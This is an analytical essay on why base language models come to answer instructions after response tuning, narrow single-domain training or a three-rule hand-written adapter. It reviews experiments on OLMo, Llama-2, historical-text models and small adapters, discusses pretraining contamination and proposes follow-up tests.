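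A combination of features seems a more likely explanation than any single one. Xie and colleagues compare their data format to continued pretraining, and for the human endings the comparison is nearly exact. A base model already assigns a relatively high probability to the second half of an article given the first, so learning to predict it requires little change. A poem after the assistant tag is less probable, as is a chat model's ending after a human opening. Training on either pushes the model away from its usual continuations, and an answer may be the most likely alternative. If so, training on unedited news after an assistant tag should also produce some answering, even without GPT-4o.

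Researchers could separate the candidates by starting from the articles with human endings and changing one thing at a time, while keeping the base model and test the same.

| Change to the human-written control | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Shorten each second half to the chat model's length and end it at a complete paragraph | length and ending |
| Train on the opening paragraphs, without any text before them | where the output starts |
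| Put the same opening paragraphs after a generated instruction | the paired format |
| Have an untuned base model write the second half, always choosing the most probable token | predictable text without a chat model's style |

The shortened version should come first, because length and ending are the only listed features that might separate the failed case from all the others. If it still fails, comparing opening paragraphs with and without an instruction would show how much the paired format adds. About 1,000 examples of each version would be enough, since at that size models trained on human and GPT-4-Turbo endings already differ by more than 2 points on MT-Bench.

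## What the base model learned in pretraining

Response tuning leaves the instructions out of the training data, yet the resulting models answer instructions. The main explanation is that the base model had already learned which responses go with which instructions, and fine-tuning only made responses more probable. Hewitt and colleagues and An and colleagues both favour it. As an argument, it has three steps:

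1. Response tuning gives the model no examples of which response belongs to which instruction.
2. After response tuning, the model's responses fit the instructions it receives.
3. The model therefore had the instruction-response mapping before response tuning, and it can only have learned it in pretraining.

### Testing the argument

Step 1 is almost exactly true. Answers contain hints about their questions, but response tuning worked about as well after Hewitt and colleagues removed the openings that restate the question. A long answer may also contain another question and its reply, for example in a quoted conversation, and removing the openings leaves such passages in. But a thousand responses probably contain only a few of them, which is very little data for learning to answer 805 varied requests.

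Step 2 is true to a degree. Evaluators accept most answers from response-tuned models, but these models miss more of the detailed requirements than instruction-tuned models and usually refuse fewer unsafe requests. The argument supports attributing to pretraining only what the models do after response tuning. It gives no reason to think that pretraining also taught the finer points, such as putting keywords after a question when the prompt asks for that.

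Step 3 can be read in two ways. The base model may have learned a single fact, that requests are followed by answers, or it may have learned separate habits that produce an answer only in combination. For example, any good language model stays on the topic of the preceding text and knows what recipes look like. If fine-tuning then makes it write complete, orderly explanations, staying on topic could be enough to produce a recipe when the request mentions one. In that case, the mapping from requests to answers would be mostly a by-product of writing coherent text.

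Response-tuned models evidently use what the user asks for as well as the subject of the request. When a user wanted three Japanese street foods, Gemma-2-9B described three, and when a prompt specified a small neural network, Llama-3.1-8B wrote one with the right number of layers. A model that only stayed on topic would often answer the tiramisu request with the history of the dessert. In either case, the ability comes from pretraining.

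An and colleagues' experiment with sample responses in a prompt supports step 3 more directly, because it leaves the base model's parameters unchanged. However, the prompt opens with a description of an assistant, including that users put their queries under one heading and that the responses go under another. The prompt therefore indicates that queries get responses, although it contains no example of a query paired with a response.

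An and colleagues also tried a bare template containing only the user's request between the headings "Query" and "Answer". Untuned models produced text relevant to the request, though the answers were much worse than with the sample responses. The relevance must come from pretraining, since the template contains neither examples nor a description. Because the bare template lacks the description as well as the sample responses, the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the sample responses.

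### Response ranking

If a base model has the mapping, we need to explain why it so rarely answers. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that it may prefer the right answer to a wrong one and still prefer something else to both, such as a further question. They call the first of these preferences the response ranking capability. Take two unrelated instruction-response pairs, (x, y) and (x′, y′). The model ranks the responses correctly for instruction x if

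$$p_{\theta}(y \mid x) > p_{\theta}(y' \mid x)$$

The left side is the probability of the correct response, and the right side is the probability of a response that suits a different instruction. Both can be tiny, so the inequality can hold for a model that never answers anything.

Here is an invented example with the tiramisu request. Its probabilities are far larger than the probabilities of real texts. No single continuation in the last row is more probable than the request for a cake recipe.

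| Continuation | Base model | Responses multiplied by 1,000 | Rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tiramisu recipe | 0.0004 | 0.4 | 0.286 |
| A list of concerns about planting trees | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.0007 |
| "Give me a recipe for cake" | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| Everything else, none of it a response | 0.979599 | 0.979599 | 0.699 |

The base model ranks the two responses correctly, since it gives the recipe 400 times the probability of the list about trees. But the request for a cake recipe is 50 times as probable as the tiramisu recipe, so the model continues with another request. In the last two columns, every text that would be a response to some instruction becomes 1,000 times as probable relative to everything else. The tiramisu recipe is now the most probable continuation and still 400 times as probable as the list.

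The same holds for any factor c that applies equally to all responses. Let Z(x) be the number that rescales the probabilities for instruction x so that they add up to 1. The new probability of a response is c p(y | x) / Z(x), and the ratio between two responses is

$$\frac{p'(y \mid x)}{p'(y' \mid x)} = \frac{c\,p(y \mid x)/Z(x)}{c\,p(y' \mid x)/Z(x)} = \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p(y' \mid x)}$$

Both c and Z(x) cancel, so the ranking of the responses stays the same. A change that does not depend on the instruction can therefore turn a model that continues requests into one that answers them, if the model already ranks the responses correctly.

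Real training won't raise the probability of all responses equally. If it multiplies the probability of y by c(y) and that of y′ by c(y′), their ratio is multiplied by c(y)/c(y′), and a large enough difference between the factors can reverse their order. Suppose the model has memorised the list about trees, so that training makes the list a million times as probable. Before rescaling, the list stands at 1 and the recipe at 0.4, and the model answers the tiramisu request with concerns about trees. Something similar may happen after training on chess games, where one kind of output becomes so probable that the request no longer affects the response. Response tuning therefore works only if the increase is fairly even across responses. Hewitt and colleagues don't measure how even it is.

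### How often base models rank responses correctly

Hewitt and colleagues tested the inequality on pairs from the Alpaca training set, with base models and the same models after instruction tuning on LIMA.

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 80.4% | 77.4% |
| OLMo-7B-Feb2024 | 74.5% | 74.3% |

Instruction tuning on about a thousand instruction-response pairs didn't make these models better at ranking responses. Llama-2-7B got slightly worse, but without error margins we can't tell whether its 3-point drop is meaningful. The rates barely changed, which is what we would expect if tuning mostly raised the probability of responses in general. The table has no rates for response-tuned models, although the explanation is about their preference for the right response.

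A model that ignored the instruction would be right 50% of the time, so 80.4% is about 30 points above chance. But ranking the correct response above one random response is much easier than picking it out from many. If each comparison were independent, a model with an 80% success rate would rank the correct response above all of ten alternatives only 11% of the time.

Shared words may explain much of the score. A tiramisu recipe mentions tiramisu, mascarpone and coffee, while a list of concerns about trees doesn't. Language models learn early that words from one part of a text recur in the next, so a model could pass most of these comparisons without having learned what a request is. A stricter test would pair the right response with a wrong one on the same topic, such as the history of tiramisu, or with a recipe that breaks a condition in the request.

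Length, however, probably makes the rates too low. Each extra token lowers the probability of a text. If every token had a probability of 0.5, a response of 10 tokens would have a probability of about one in a thousand, and one of 20 tokens about one in a million. A short wrong response can easily be more probable than a long right one just because it is shorter. The right response is equally likely to be the longer or the shorter of the two, so differences in length push the rate towards 50%.

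Researchers could correct for length by asking how much the instruction raises the probability of each response:

$$\log p_{\theta}(y \mid x) - \log p_{\theta}(y \mid \varnothing)$$

Here ∅ is the empty instruction, as in the objective for response tuning. A long response has a low probability in both terms, so most of the effect of length cancels. This score would also be a better test of the explanation. If training multiplies a response's probability by the same factor whatever the instruction, that factor cancels too. If the factor differs between responses, training could change which response is more probable, but not their ranking by this score. With the same-topic comparisons added, the test would show whether the mapping is more than a preference for related words.

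### Reading an ability before and after tuning

Comparing the probabilities a base model assigns to fixed texts can show abilities that it doesn't display when someone asks it a question. Drożdż and Heilbron (2026), in *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, used both methods to test whether models keep track of objects in a story. In their short stories, characters move up to four objects between up to four places. In the direct test, the model gives a one-word answer to a question about where one object ends up. In the indirect test, the researchers compare the probabilities of two continuations, one with the right location and one with a wrong location.

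Drożdż and Heilbron ran 550 trials of each version. On direct questions, instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 scored up to 52.4 percentage points higher than their base models. In the probability comparison, tuning did not generally improve scores, and the smallest model's score fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. They conclude that instruction tuning helps a model express what it has tracked "without deepening the underlying capability".

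Unlike the response-ranking test, this experiment controls for associations between particular objects and places. Drożdż and Heilbron also replaced the familiar objects with invented words or with things that made no sense in the scene, and the models did about as well, so such associations can't explain the results. But the experiment covers only one ability, and a base model that already scores 88.5% has little room to improve. Instruction tuning could still improve abilities in which the base model is weak.

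Tuning on small instruction datasets doesn't raise scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. An and colleagues tuned models on Alpaca, Dolly or LIMA, with or without the instructions, and all 24 tuned versions averaged lower than their base models on six such tests. Mistral-7B-v0.3, for example, averaged 56.5 before tuning and between 48.7 and 51.3 afterwards.

Other tuning data can raise such scores. In *Aligning Instruction Tuning with Pre-training*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) looked for subjects that were common in a model's pretraining corpus but rare in its instruction data, such as code and scientific literature. They turned texts on these subjects into instruction-response pairs and added them to the usual tuning data. Average scores rose by 3.8 points for OLMo, 1.1 for MAP-Neo and 0.9 for Pythia over tuning on the usual data alone. The texts came from each model's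 own pretraining corpus, so the new pairs may have helped the model use what it had already read. But a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote the questions and answers, and it may have added new knowledge.

### Where a base model could have seen requests and answers

Tracing the mapping to pretraining doesn't show which texts the model learned it from. One possible source is ordinary writing in which people ask and answer questions, such as forum threads, interviews, advice columns and textbooks. An and colleagues suggest that models may learn how requests and answers fit together from Stack Exchange threads, which are common in pretraining data.

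The base model may also have learned to follow instructions from chatbot transcripts. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, people have posted many of their conversations with chatbots online, where web crawlers can collect them. If the pretraining data included such transcripts, fine-tuning on responses may simply bring out assistant behavior the model had already learned.

Developers can also deliberately add instruction-response pairs to the pretraining data. A model trained on enough of these has in effect already been instruction-tuned, although its developers still call it a base model.

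If ordinary writing is enough to teach instruction following, any model pretrained on large and varied human text should need only a little more training before it answers requests. If the ability comes from transcripts or added instruction-response pairs, response tuning brings back what other people's instruction tuning had put into the pretraining data. Its success would then be weak evidence about how much instruction data a model needs in total, because the model would have seen some in pretraining.

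### OLMo and the contamination question

Hewitt and colleagues chose OLMo-7B-Feb2024 to address the worry that instruction-response pairs might have been added to the pretraining data. According to *OLMo* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, the model's full training data are public, along with the code that produces them and tools for analysing them. The paper mentions instruction data only for adapting the model after pretraining.

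Dolma, OLMo's pretraining corpus, is public, but nobody can read trillions of tokens to check for instruction-following data. Hewitt therefore asked the developers whether the version used for OLMo had "explicitly instruction-following data" in it. Ecosyste.ms, an index of software projects, lists his question on Dolma's public page. Hewitt and colleagues cite this exchange when they state that the developers did not intentionally include any such data.

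A pretraining corpus can contain instruction data that nobody added intentionally. In a datasheet for an early version of Dolma, OLMo's pretraining corpus, OLMo's developer, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2023), lists the sources as web pages, academic articles, code from GitHub, encyclopedia articles and Project Gutenberg books. The web pages may include forums, so OLMo very probably read ordinary questions and answers. They could also contain some chatbot transcripts, since the datasheet dates from August 2023, about nine months after ChatGPT's release. The OLMo results therefore make intentionally added instruction data an unlikely source of the mapping from instructions to responses, but they don't show whether it came from ordinary writing or stray transcripts. Since the corpus is public, researchers could search it to estimate how many transcripts it contains.

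An and colleagues give two answers to the contamination worry. The first is that their base models don't respond properly to instructions before tuning, so the pretraining data probably contain little text in their chat template. This answer is weak, because their own main claim is that a base model can have an ability without showing it. A model could have been trained on many instruction-response pairs among trillions of other tokens and still continue most requests instead of answering them.

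An and colleagues' second answer, a run with OLMo-7B, is better evidence. After response tuning, the model won 37% of comparisons with its instruction-tuned counterpart. They cite Hewitt and colleagues for the claim that OLMo-7B's pretraining data contain no such pairs, so the two papers provide separate experiments but only one source of information about the data.

In experiments by Hewitt and colleagues, response tuning comes about as close to instruction tuning with OLMo as it does with Llama-2-7B. If response tuning worked mainly because instruction data had been added to pretraining, OLMo should do clearly worse than models that may have had such data. Deliberately added instruction-response pairs are therefore probably not needed, though they may well help models that have had them.

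### Newer base models

Hewitt and colleagues cite the 2024 report on DeepSeek LLM as an example of instruction data in pretraining. Since then, the stages between raw pretraining and the release of a base model have made it harder to tell whether the model has seen such data. Olmo 3, a later model in the OLMo family, is called a base model only after pretraining, mid-training and then training on long texts. Ai2 describes the mid-training data as "Higher-quality, domain-focused mixtures" that refine the model partway through. This description doesn't mention instruction-response pairs or rule them out.

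Mid-training matters more than its share of the data suggests. It comes late, so the model has less chance to forget what it learned there. It also uses a selected set of material, so instruction-response pairs that would be a tiny part of a web corpus could be a noticeable part of the mid-training mixture. A base model from 2025 or 2026 may therefore have trained on many more of these pairs than the word "base" suggests. For the same reason, the results with OLMo-7B-Feb2024 don't carry over to later OLMo models, including the OLMo 2 models in the story-tracking experiment.

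If a base model saw instruction data in pretraining, success with response tuning would be weak evidence about what a model learns from ordinary text. A failure would be more informative, because it would mean that even a model pretrained on instruction data needs to see instruction-response pairs again.

Open models allow a better experiment. The OLMo developers released hundreds of intermediate versions of their first models, saved at different points in pretraining, and Ai2 offers downloadable materials for each stage of Olmo 3. Researchers could apply response tuning to versions saved just before and just after mid-training. They could also measure response ranking in both, which needs no fine-tuning. A large improvement after mid-training would suggest that the model learned the mapping from the mid-training data, while similar results would suggest that it had learned the mapping earlier.

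Researchers could test the effect of ordinary writing directly by pretraining one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without questions and answers. This would be expensive, and deciding what to remove is hard. Forum threads and chatbot transcripts are fairly easy to recognise, but novels contain dialogue, textbooks contain exercises, and a heading such as "How to prune roses" works much like a request for the text below it. A strict filter would remove so much that the second model might be worse at everything.

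### Models trained on old books

Training only on text from before the computer age is another way to exclude chatbot transcripts and instruction datasets. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) describes an early example, GPT-1914, a 774-million-parameter model trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914. It continues old passages in a convincing period style, though with little coherence. This shows that old books can produce a working base model, but its makers used it to continue passages, not to answer requests.

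Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a much larger model and then taught it to follow instructions. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters, about as many as Llama-2-7B. Its corpus contains 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from books in Harvard's library. The rest includes 193 million tokens of British parliamentary debates, 39 million of Old Bailey court proceedings, and a small collection of dialogues. Such records contain real questions and answers, as do catechisms of the period, which teach religious doctrine in that form.

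Luo and colleagues fine-tuned this model on 1,000 instruction-response pairs modelled on LIMA. They built the responses from passages in old documents and used a program to reject any response with words not found in its source passage, apart from common function words and minor corrections. Claude Opus, a modern model, wrote the instructions, and people checked them for anachronisms. They trained a second version on 287,860 pairs, with instructions written by a fine-tuned copy of TypewriterLM.

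Luo and colleagues evaluated TypewriterLM on the 376 AlpacaEval instructions that a model with only historical knowledge could plausibly answer. They compared its responses with those of GPT-1900, a smaller historical model trained on responses written freely by a modern model. TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons after training on the 1,000 pairs and 42.0% after training on the larger set. So a model whose pretraining data almost certainly contained no chatbot transcripts can learn from a thousand examples to answer about as well as GPT-1900.

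However, GPT-1900 is a weak model to compare against. On the part of IFEval suited to historical models, it met only 15.4% of the individual requirements under strict scoring, and neither version of TypewriterLM differed significantly from it. These models can give an answer but rarely meet exact requirements.

TypewriterLM was fine-tuned on instructions as well as responses, so it doesn't repeat the response-tuning experiment. Its results are compatible with the base model having learned from old books how to map instructions to responses, but the thousand fine-tuning pairs may have taught part of that mapping. Luo and colleagues have released the model and the data, so anyone could fine-tune the base model on the responses alone. If it still answered requests, chatbot transcripts and instruction data added to pretraining would be unlikely explanations.

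### What tuning brought out in the historical models

Luo and colleagues also described historical events to the models and asked what each event was and when it took place. A modern model judged whether each answer contained correct information beyond what was in the question. For the 576 events from before the cutoff, the base TypewriterLM succeeded 6.1% of the time and the version tuned on 1,000 pairs succeeded 20.5% of the time. A thousand short texts on mixed subjects can't have taught the model about many of these events, so most of the improvement must come from better use of what it had already read. When answers also had to give the correct year, the success rate rose only from 0.9% to 3.6%, so most of the additional successes lacked the correct year.

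With the larger set of pairs, the rate was 20.3% when the year didn't count, almost the same as with the thousand, and 6.2% when the year did count, which was higher than with the thousand. This suggests that a small set is enough to make the model attempt an explanation, while more examples help it include every part of the answer. The larger set may also have contained some of the facts, so the higher rate when the year counted is harder to interpret.

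The rise was much bigger for talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. On events before its own cutoff, its rate went from 8.8% to 53.3%. But its tuning was much more extensive. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) first fine-tuned it on pairs extracted from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and other old reference works. They then trained it on its own answers, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, and finally on conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Both encyclopedia entries and conversations with a modern model can teach facts directly, so we can't attribute the whole rise to knowledge from pretraining.

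The scores from talkie's training also suggest that old reference works are not enough to make a good assistant. After training on pairs from the old books, the model's average rating for instruction following was only 2.0 out of 5. It rose to 3.4 during the stage with the judge. The pairs from the books may have been too uniform, since cookbooks and dictionaries contain few of the requests that people make of an assistant. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the modern judge shaped the model's behaviour. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters came out of this stage speaking in lists like those in web articles.

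### Leaks and weak models

Both historical corpora contain some text from after their cutoff dates. Levine and colleagues found that talkie can produce some details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. TypewriterLM produced something correct about at most 0.6% of the 1,168 later events, or about seven. Luo and colleagues traced two of its leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals or similar series that began before 1913 and continued after it. The library catalogue gave only the year each series began.

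These leaks matter a great deal for testing whether a model can predict the future, but much less here, because printed volumes from the 1960s contain no chatbot transcripts. The modern models that helped with the tuning are a bigger problem here, and response tuning on old texts alone would avoid it.

If response tuning failed on a historical model, the cause might be a weak base model. TypewriterLM was trained on about 140 billion tokens, which took more than two passes through its corpus, whereas the OLMo models were trained on at least 2 trillion. Scanning errors also make old text less useful for training. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on text from conventional scanning software reached only 30% of the learning efficiency of models trained on human transcriptions. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70%.

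Modern wording also puts these models at a disadvantage. Luo and colleagues removed the questions that needed modern knowledge from a test of everyday common sense and had a modern model rewrite the rest in the style of around 1800. TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while that of GPT-2 XL, a modern model from 2019, fell from 48.2% to 41.2%. A fair test of these models' instruction following should therefore also use requests written in period language.

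The *talkie 13b* collection from talkie-lm includes a second base model with the same architecture and training computation as talkie, but trained on modern web pages. It shares talkie's weaknesses except for the age of its text, so comparing the two would make a failure easier to interpret. Researchers could fine-tune both on the same old responses, without instructions, and give them the same simple requests. If both answered about equally well, the web text would have contributed little. If only the web model answered well, the cause could be forum threads, chatbot transcripts or just cleaner text, and researchers would have to remove these from the web data one at a time to find out which.

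## How small a change makes a base model answer

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the change from a base model to one that answers is very simple, so many kinds of training happen to make it. This would explain why training on data as different as poems, maths problems and responses without instructions has the same effect. This second explanation depends on the first, that base models learn in pretraining which answers fit which requests, because a simple change can work only if the base model already has most of what it needs to answer.

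### Where a base model and a chat model differ

Lin and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with its official chat version one token at a time. They had the chat version answer 1,000 requests, taking the most probable token at every step. At each position they gave the base model the request and the chat version's answer up to that point, then checked how the base model ranked the chat version's next token.

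The token chosen by Llama-2's chat version was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and its second or third choice at another 14.5%. Lin and colleagues call the remaining positions shifted and put their share at 5% to 7% for three pairs of models, although the Llama-2 averages imply 7.8%. Llama-2's chat version had also gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the other two tuned models had not, and their results were similar.

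The shifted tokens mostly concern style or caution, such as "However", "Here", "Thank" and "sorry". In one answer about a dog breed, the key word "Chihuahua" and the breed's weight and length were all the base model's first choices. The two models agree more as an answer goes on. Soon after the fifth token, the chat version's choice ranks above fifth on average in the base model's list. Lin and colleagues report that the base model can write a fluent answer by itself given an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The".

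However, in this comparison the base model always continued from text that the chat version had written, so its mistakes never accumulated. It could not write three quarters of an answer alone. If each token matched independently with a probability of 0.777, the base model would reproduce the chat version's first ten tokens only 8% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the mismatches are concentrated at the start, and a single mismatch may lead the base model to write something other than an answer, such as a forum post.

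Even if only a few tokens change, the changes may not be simple. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a weak chess engine and a strong one. The two might choose the same move 95% of the time, but working out which of the weak engine's moves to replace, and with what, could still be very complicated. Similarly, a model might need a detailed understanding of a request to know where a "However" belongs. We can't tell from the token comparison whether it does. A short procedure that decides which tokens to change, using almost no information about the request, would be better evidence that the changes are simple.

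### Three hand-written rules

Hewitt and colleagues wrote such a procedure, a rule-based adapter that changes Llama-2-7B's token probabilities as it writes and leaves its parameters alone. The adapted model's probability for the next token w is

$$p_a(w \mid h) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid h)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid h)}{Z(h)}$$

Here h is all the text so far, including the request, and Z(h) is the sum of the products over all tokens. Dividing by Z(h) makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Because the formula multiplies the two probabilities, a token needs reasonable support from both the base model and the rules. An average would give a fairly high probability to any token that either strongly favoured.

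Each rule gives every token a score, which is zero if the rule doesn't apply. If r(w, h) is the sum of a token's three scores, the rules' probability is

$$p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid h) = \frac{e^{r(w,h)}}{\sum_{v} e^{r(v,h)}}$$

The denominator is the same for every token at a given position, so it cancels when Z(h) rescales the result. The adapter therefore multiplies each token's base probability by e<sup>r</sup> and then rescales.

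| Rule | Token | Score | Factor before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending | end-of-sequence token | 15 × response length / 250 | 20 at token 50, 403 at token 100 |
| Word changes | left angle bracket (two forms), vertical bar | −4 | 0.018 |
| Word changes | "I" (two forms) | −5 | 0.0067 |
| Word changes | "We", "What" | −3 | 0.050 |
| Word changes | "should" | −6 | 0.0025 |
| Word changes | asterisk, hyphen, one or two hash signs, indentation, line break, exclamation mark | +1 | 2.7 |
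| Repetition | any token already used | −1.5 | 0.22 |

Suppose the base model gives a probability of 0.40 to "I", the first word of "I don't know", and 0.02 to "Players", the first word of a real answer. The penalty reduces 0.40 to about 0.0027 before rescaling, so "Players" is now about seven times as probable as "I". The model starts to answer because the adapter has made a common non-answer much less likely.

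The ending rule makes stopping more likely as the answer gets longer. At token 20 it multiplies the probability of stopping by only 3.3, and the answer continues. At token 100 its score is 6, so it multiplies the probability by about 403. If the base model gave the end-of-sequence token a probability of 0.001, that probability rises to 0.403, ahead of a word at 0.30 that hasn't appeared yet. If the word has already appeared, the repetition rule lowers its probability to 0.067, which makes stopping more likely still.

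Each rule corrects a fault in the base model's output. Besides running on and copying the template's tags, base models produce common phrases such as "I don't know", according to the plain-language account by Hewitt and colleagues. They also tend to write a reasonable first sentence and then reword it instead of adding anything useful. None of the rules mentions a subject or a type of request.

With all three rules, Llama-2-7B's win rate against its instruction-tuned version rose from 2.4% to 24.4%, about as high as the best result from single-domain training. The win rate was 10.4% without the ending rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule, and 16.3% without the word changes.

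These drops total 32 points, but the whole adapter gains only 22, so the rules must partly depend on one another. For example, stopping in time helps little if the text before the stop consists of template tags. With any two of the rules, though, the model still scores at least 8 points above the untuned one.

### How far to trust the adapter

Hewitt and colleagues print three of the adapted model's answers without selecting them for quality. The model describes kickball as a game like baseball in which players use their feet instead of bats. When asked how US states got their names, it starts with the country's size, population and first European settlers. When asked for actors who began their careers on Broadway, it introduces a list of actors but then lists shows and films. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that only the kickball answer is good, though they consider many of the unprinted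 answers more reasonable.

Both poor answers are orderly and on the right subject, as we would expect from a model that only stays on topic. The adapter is therefore evidence of instruction following only in the weakest sense.

The rules were also fitted closely to one model. Hewitt and colleagues adjusted the words and weights by hand while watching results on their 56 validation instructions. They had much more room for fitting when picking 15 tokens from a large vocabulary than when choosing one of five training lengths for the trained models. Testing on 805 instructions can reveal rules that work only on the validation set, but not rules that suit only Llama-2-7B. "I" and "We" are on the list because this model used them to refuse harmless requests. The paper has no results for the adapter with OLMo. The standard deviation of 0.40 doesn't show how well the rules would suit another model,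 since it comes from comparing one set of rules with five instruction-tuned opponents.

Part of the gain probably comes from fixing a problem the chat template creates, since the penalties on the angle bracket and vertical bar discourage the model from copying the template's tags. Lin and colleagues found that a simple Markdown-style template consistently elicits responses from base models. With that template, Llama-2-7B might have started well above 2.4%, leaving less room for the rules to improve it.

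The paper describes the repetition rule as a penalty on tokens already in the response, but the published code also penalizes every token of the instruction and the assistant tag, because it collects used tokens from the end of the user tag onwards. In a request about kickball, the tokens that spell the word start with a factor of 0.22 before the model has written anything. The template also contains line breaks, so the penalty of 1.5 always outweighs the bonus of 1 for a line break, and the adapter slightly discourages line breaks instead of encouraging them.

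If Hewitt and colleagues ran this code, their adapter does use the request, but only crudely. It makes the model less likely to repeat the question, a common fault of base models. It also makes the request's own words less probable, so it can't be what connects an answer to its request, and the conclusion that the base model supplies this connection still holds. The drop to 14.3% without the rule is harder to interpret, because removing the rule removes the penalty on repeating the question as well as the penalty on repeating the answer.

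Two other discrepancies matter less. "What" has a score of −5 in the code and −3 in the paper's table of weights. According to a comment in the code, the ending rule stops working after about 250 tokens, but every response had ended by then.

The adapter shows that a simple change can be enough, but not that training makes this particular change. Hewitt and colleagues ask whether single-domain training teaches a model these rules, and answer "Probably not." Poems use "I" freely, so training on poems is unlikely to suppress it. Only the ending rule has an obvious counterpart in all the datasets, since every training example ends with the end-of-sequence token. Chess games also end this way and contain none of the penalised words, yet models trained on them reply to nearly everything with a game. Training data with these properties is evidently not enough if it also pushes the model hard towards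 one kind of text.

### Measuring the change in bits

In their plain-language account, Hewitt and colleagues put the adapter at about 20 lines of Python, which is an informal measure of simplicity. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a formal one. They ask for the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it can use a model's parameters for free:

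$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

T is the task, δ is the required score, and P<sub>θ</sub> is a program with access to the parameters θ. The program's length is measured in bits and includes any prompt, training examples or adapter weights it contains, but not standard Python libraries. If a base model already has most of what a task needs, a short program should be enough to achieve a high score.

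Nobody can compute the true minimum, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit on it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues built three kinds of program, which contained either a compressed prompt, compressed examples on which the program first trained the model, or the weights of a small trained adapter. The main experiments used base models from the end of the first stage of pretraining, before any mid-training.

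IFEval, one of the tasks, tests instruction following directly, in the demanding sense of meeting exact requirements. The best scores required programs slightly longer than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes). Shorter programs, usually prompts, brought modest gains. In a further comparison, the base model Olmo3-7B reached its best score, 68.5%, with a program of about 25 million bits. With 100,000 bits, the base models still scored far below their best.

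A much smaller program, of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte), raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2% on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, while the untuned models scored between 2.6% and 29.6%. The paper's summary that adaptation often takes just a few kilobytes therefore describes mathematics and translation better than it describes IFEval.

Twenty lines of code, or roughly 10,000 bits, can make a base model answer, but the programs that best met exact requirements were more than a thousand times as long. This fits the earlier experiments, which found that a base model can easily be made to answer roughly but is harder to make precise. The comparison is loose because the adapter's 24.4% is a win rate, not an IFEval score. There may also be a much shorter program for IFEval that nobody has found.

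Even programs built on a randomly initialised Olmo3-7B, with no pretraining at all, reached 26.6% on IFEval, so pretraining added about 42 points.

Post-training is the full sequence of tuning that turns a base model into a released assistant. After it, programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference to the scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training makes abilities from pretraining much easier to reach. The evidence is less clear for IFEval because, as they note, the models' post-training data included IFEval's training examples.

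### Small adapters inside the model

The hand-written rules change only the model's final token scores, but training can also make small changes inside the model. *ReFT* (2024) describes LoReFT, a method that keeps all the original parameters fixed and learns to edit the model's internal states at a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt. The researchers applied it to Llama-2-7B, training on instruction-response pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. They evaluated the result on an older version of AlpacaEval, which compared its responses with those of text-davinci-003 and did not correct for length.

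| Training of Llama-2-7B | Trained parameters, as a share of the model | Win rate against text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 100% | 80.9% |
| LoRA | 0.1245% | 81.5% |
| LoReFT | 0.0039% | 85.6% |
| LoReFT, 1,000 examples | 0.0039% | 81.9% |

The LoReFT adapter has roughly 270,000 trained parameters, compared with the model's 7 billion, and takes up about a megabyte. That is close to the size of the programs that got the best IFEval scores, although the two experiments measure different things. Training the adapter on 1,000 examples took 18 minutes on one processor.

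This is direct evidence that a very small change can make a base model follow instructions about as well as ordinary fine-tuning does. The evidence that it does better than full fine-tuning is weaker, because the researchers took the figures for full fine-tuning and LoRA from earlier work.

LoReFT edits only the model's representations of the prompt, and the model then writes the whole answer with its original parameters. Lin and colleagues found that base and tuned models differ most in the first few tokens of a response. Both results suggest that a base model needs little further correction once it has begun to answer.

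But LoReFT's training data included the instructions, so its results don't show that such a small adapter could learn to answer from responses or poems alone. The adapter's small size also doesn't show that it only brings out an existing ability, and *ReFT* leaves open whether the edits strengthen existing pathways or create new ones. Training the same adapter on LIMA's responses without their instructions would address both questions together, since the data would provide little information about a new mapping from instructions to responses and the adapter would have little capacity to learn one.

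### Why narrow training has a general effect

A small change may be enough to make a base model answer, but training on poems doesn't require a change that applies to every request. The model could reach an equally low training loss by learning to write a poem when asked for one and otherwise behaving as before.

The training objective suggests why a model trained only on poems also learns to answer other requests. Training pushes hardest on the tokens to which the base model gave a low probability. A model that has memorised a famous poem already predicts most of its lines well once the poem has started, but it lacks the tendency to start the poem when asked and to end the text afterwards. If the model uses the same mechanism to respond to any request, strengthening it for poems also strengthens it for recipes. To answer only poem requests, the model would have to suppress this effect on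 every other request, and the loss doesn't reward that.

This argument has not been tested directly, and the chess result doesn't fit it well. A header with the players' ratings normally comes before a list of moves, so a base model should already expect a game and need little correction. Yet chess training has the strongest general effect, and in the wrong direction. Researchers could test the argument by training a second copy of the model on poems while requiring it to keep the base model's behaviour on unrelated requests. If the general change is easier, this copy should need more updates than the first, or a larger change to its parameters, to predict the poems equally well.

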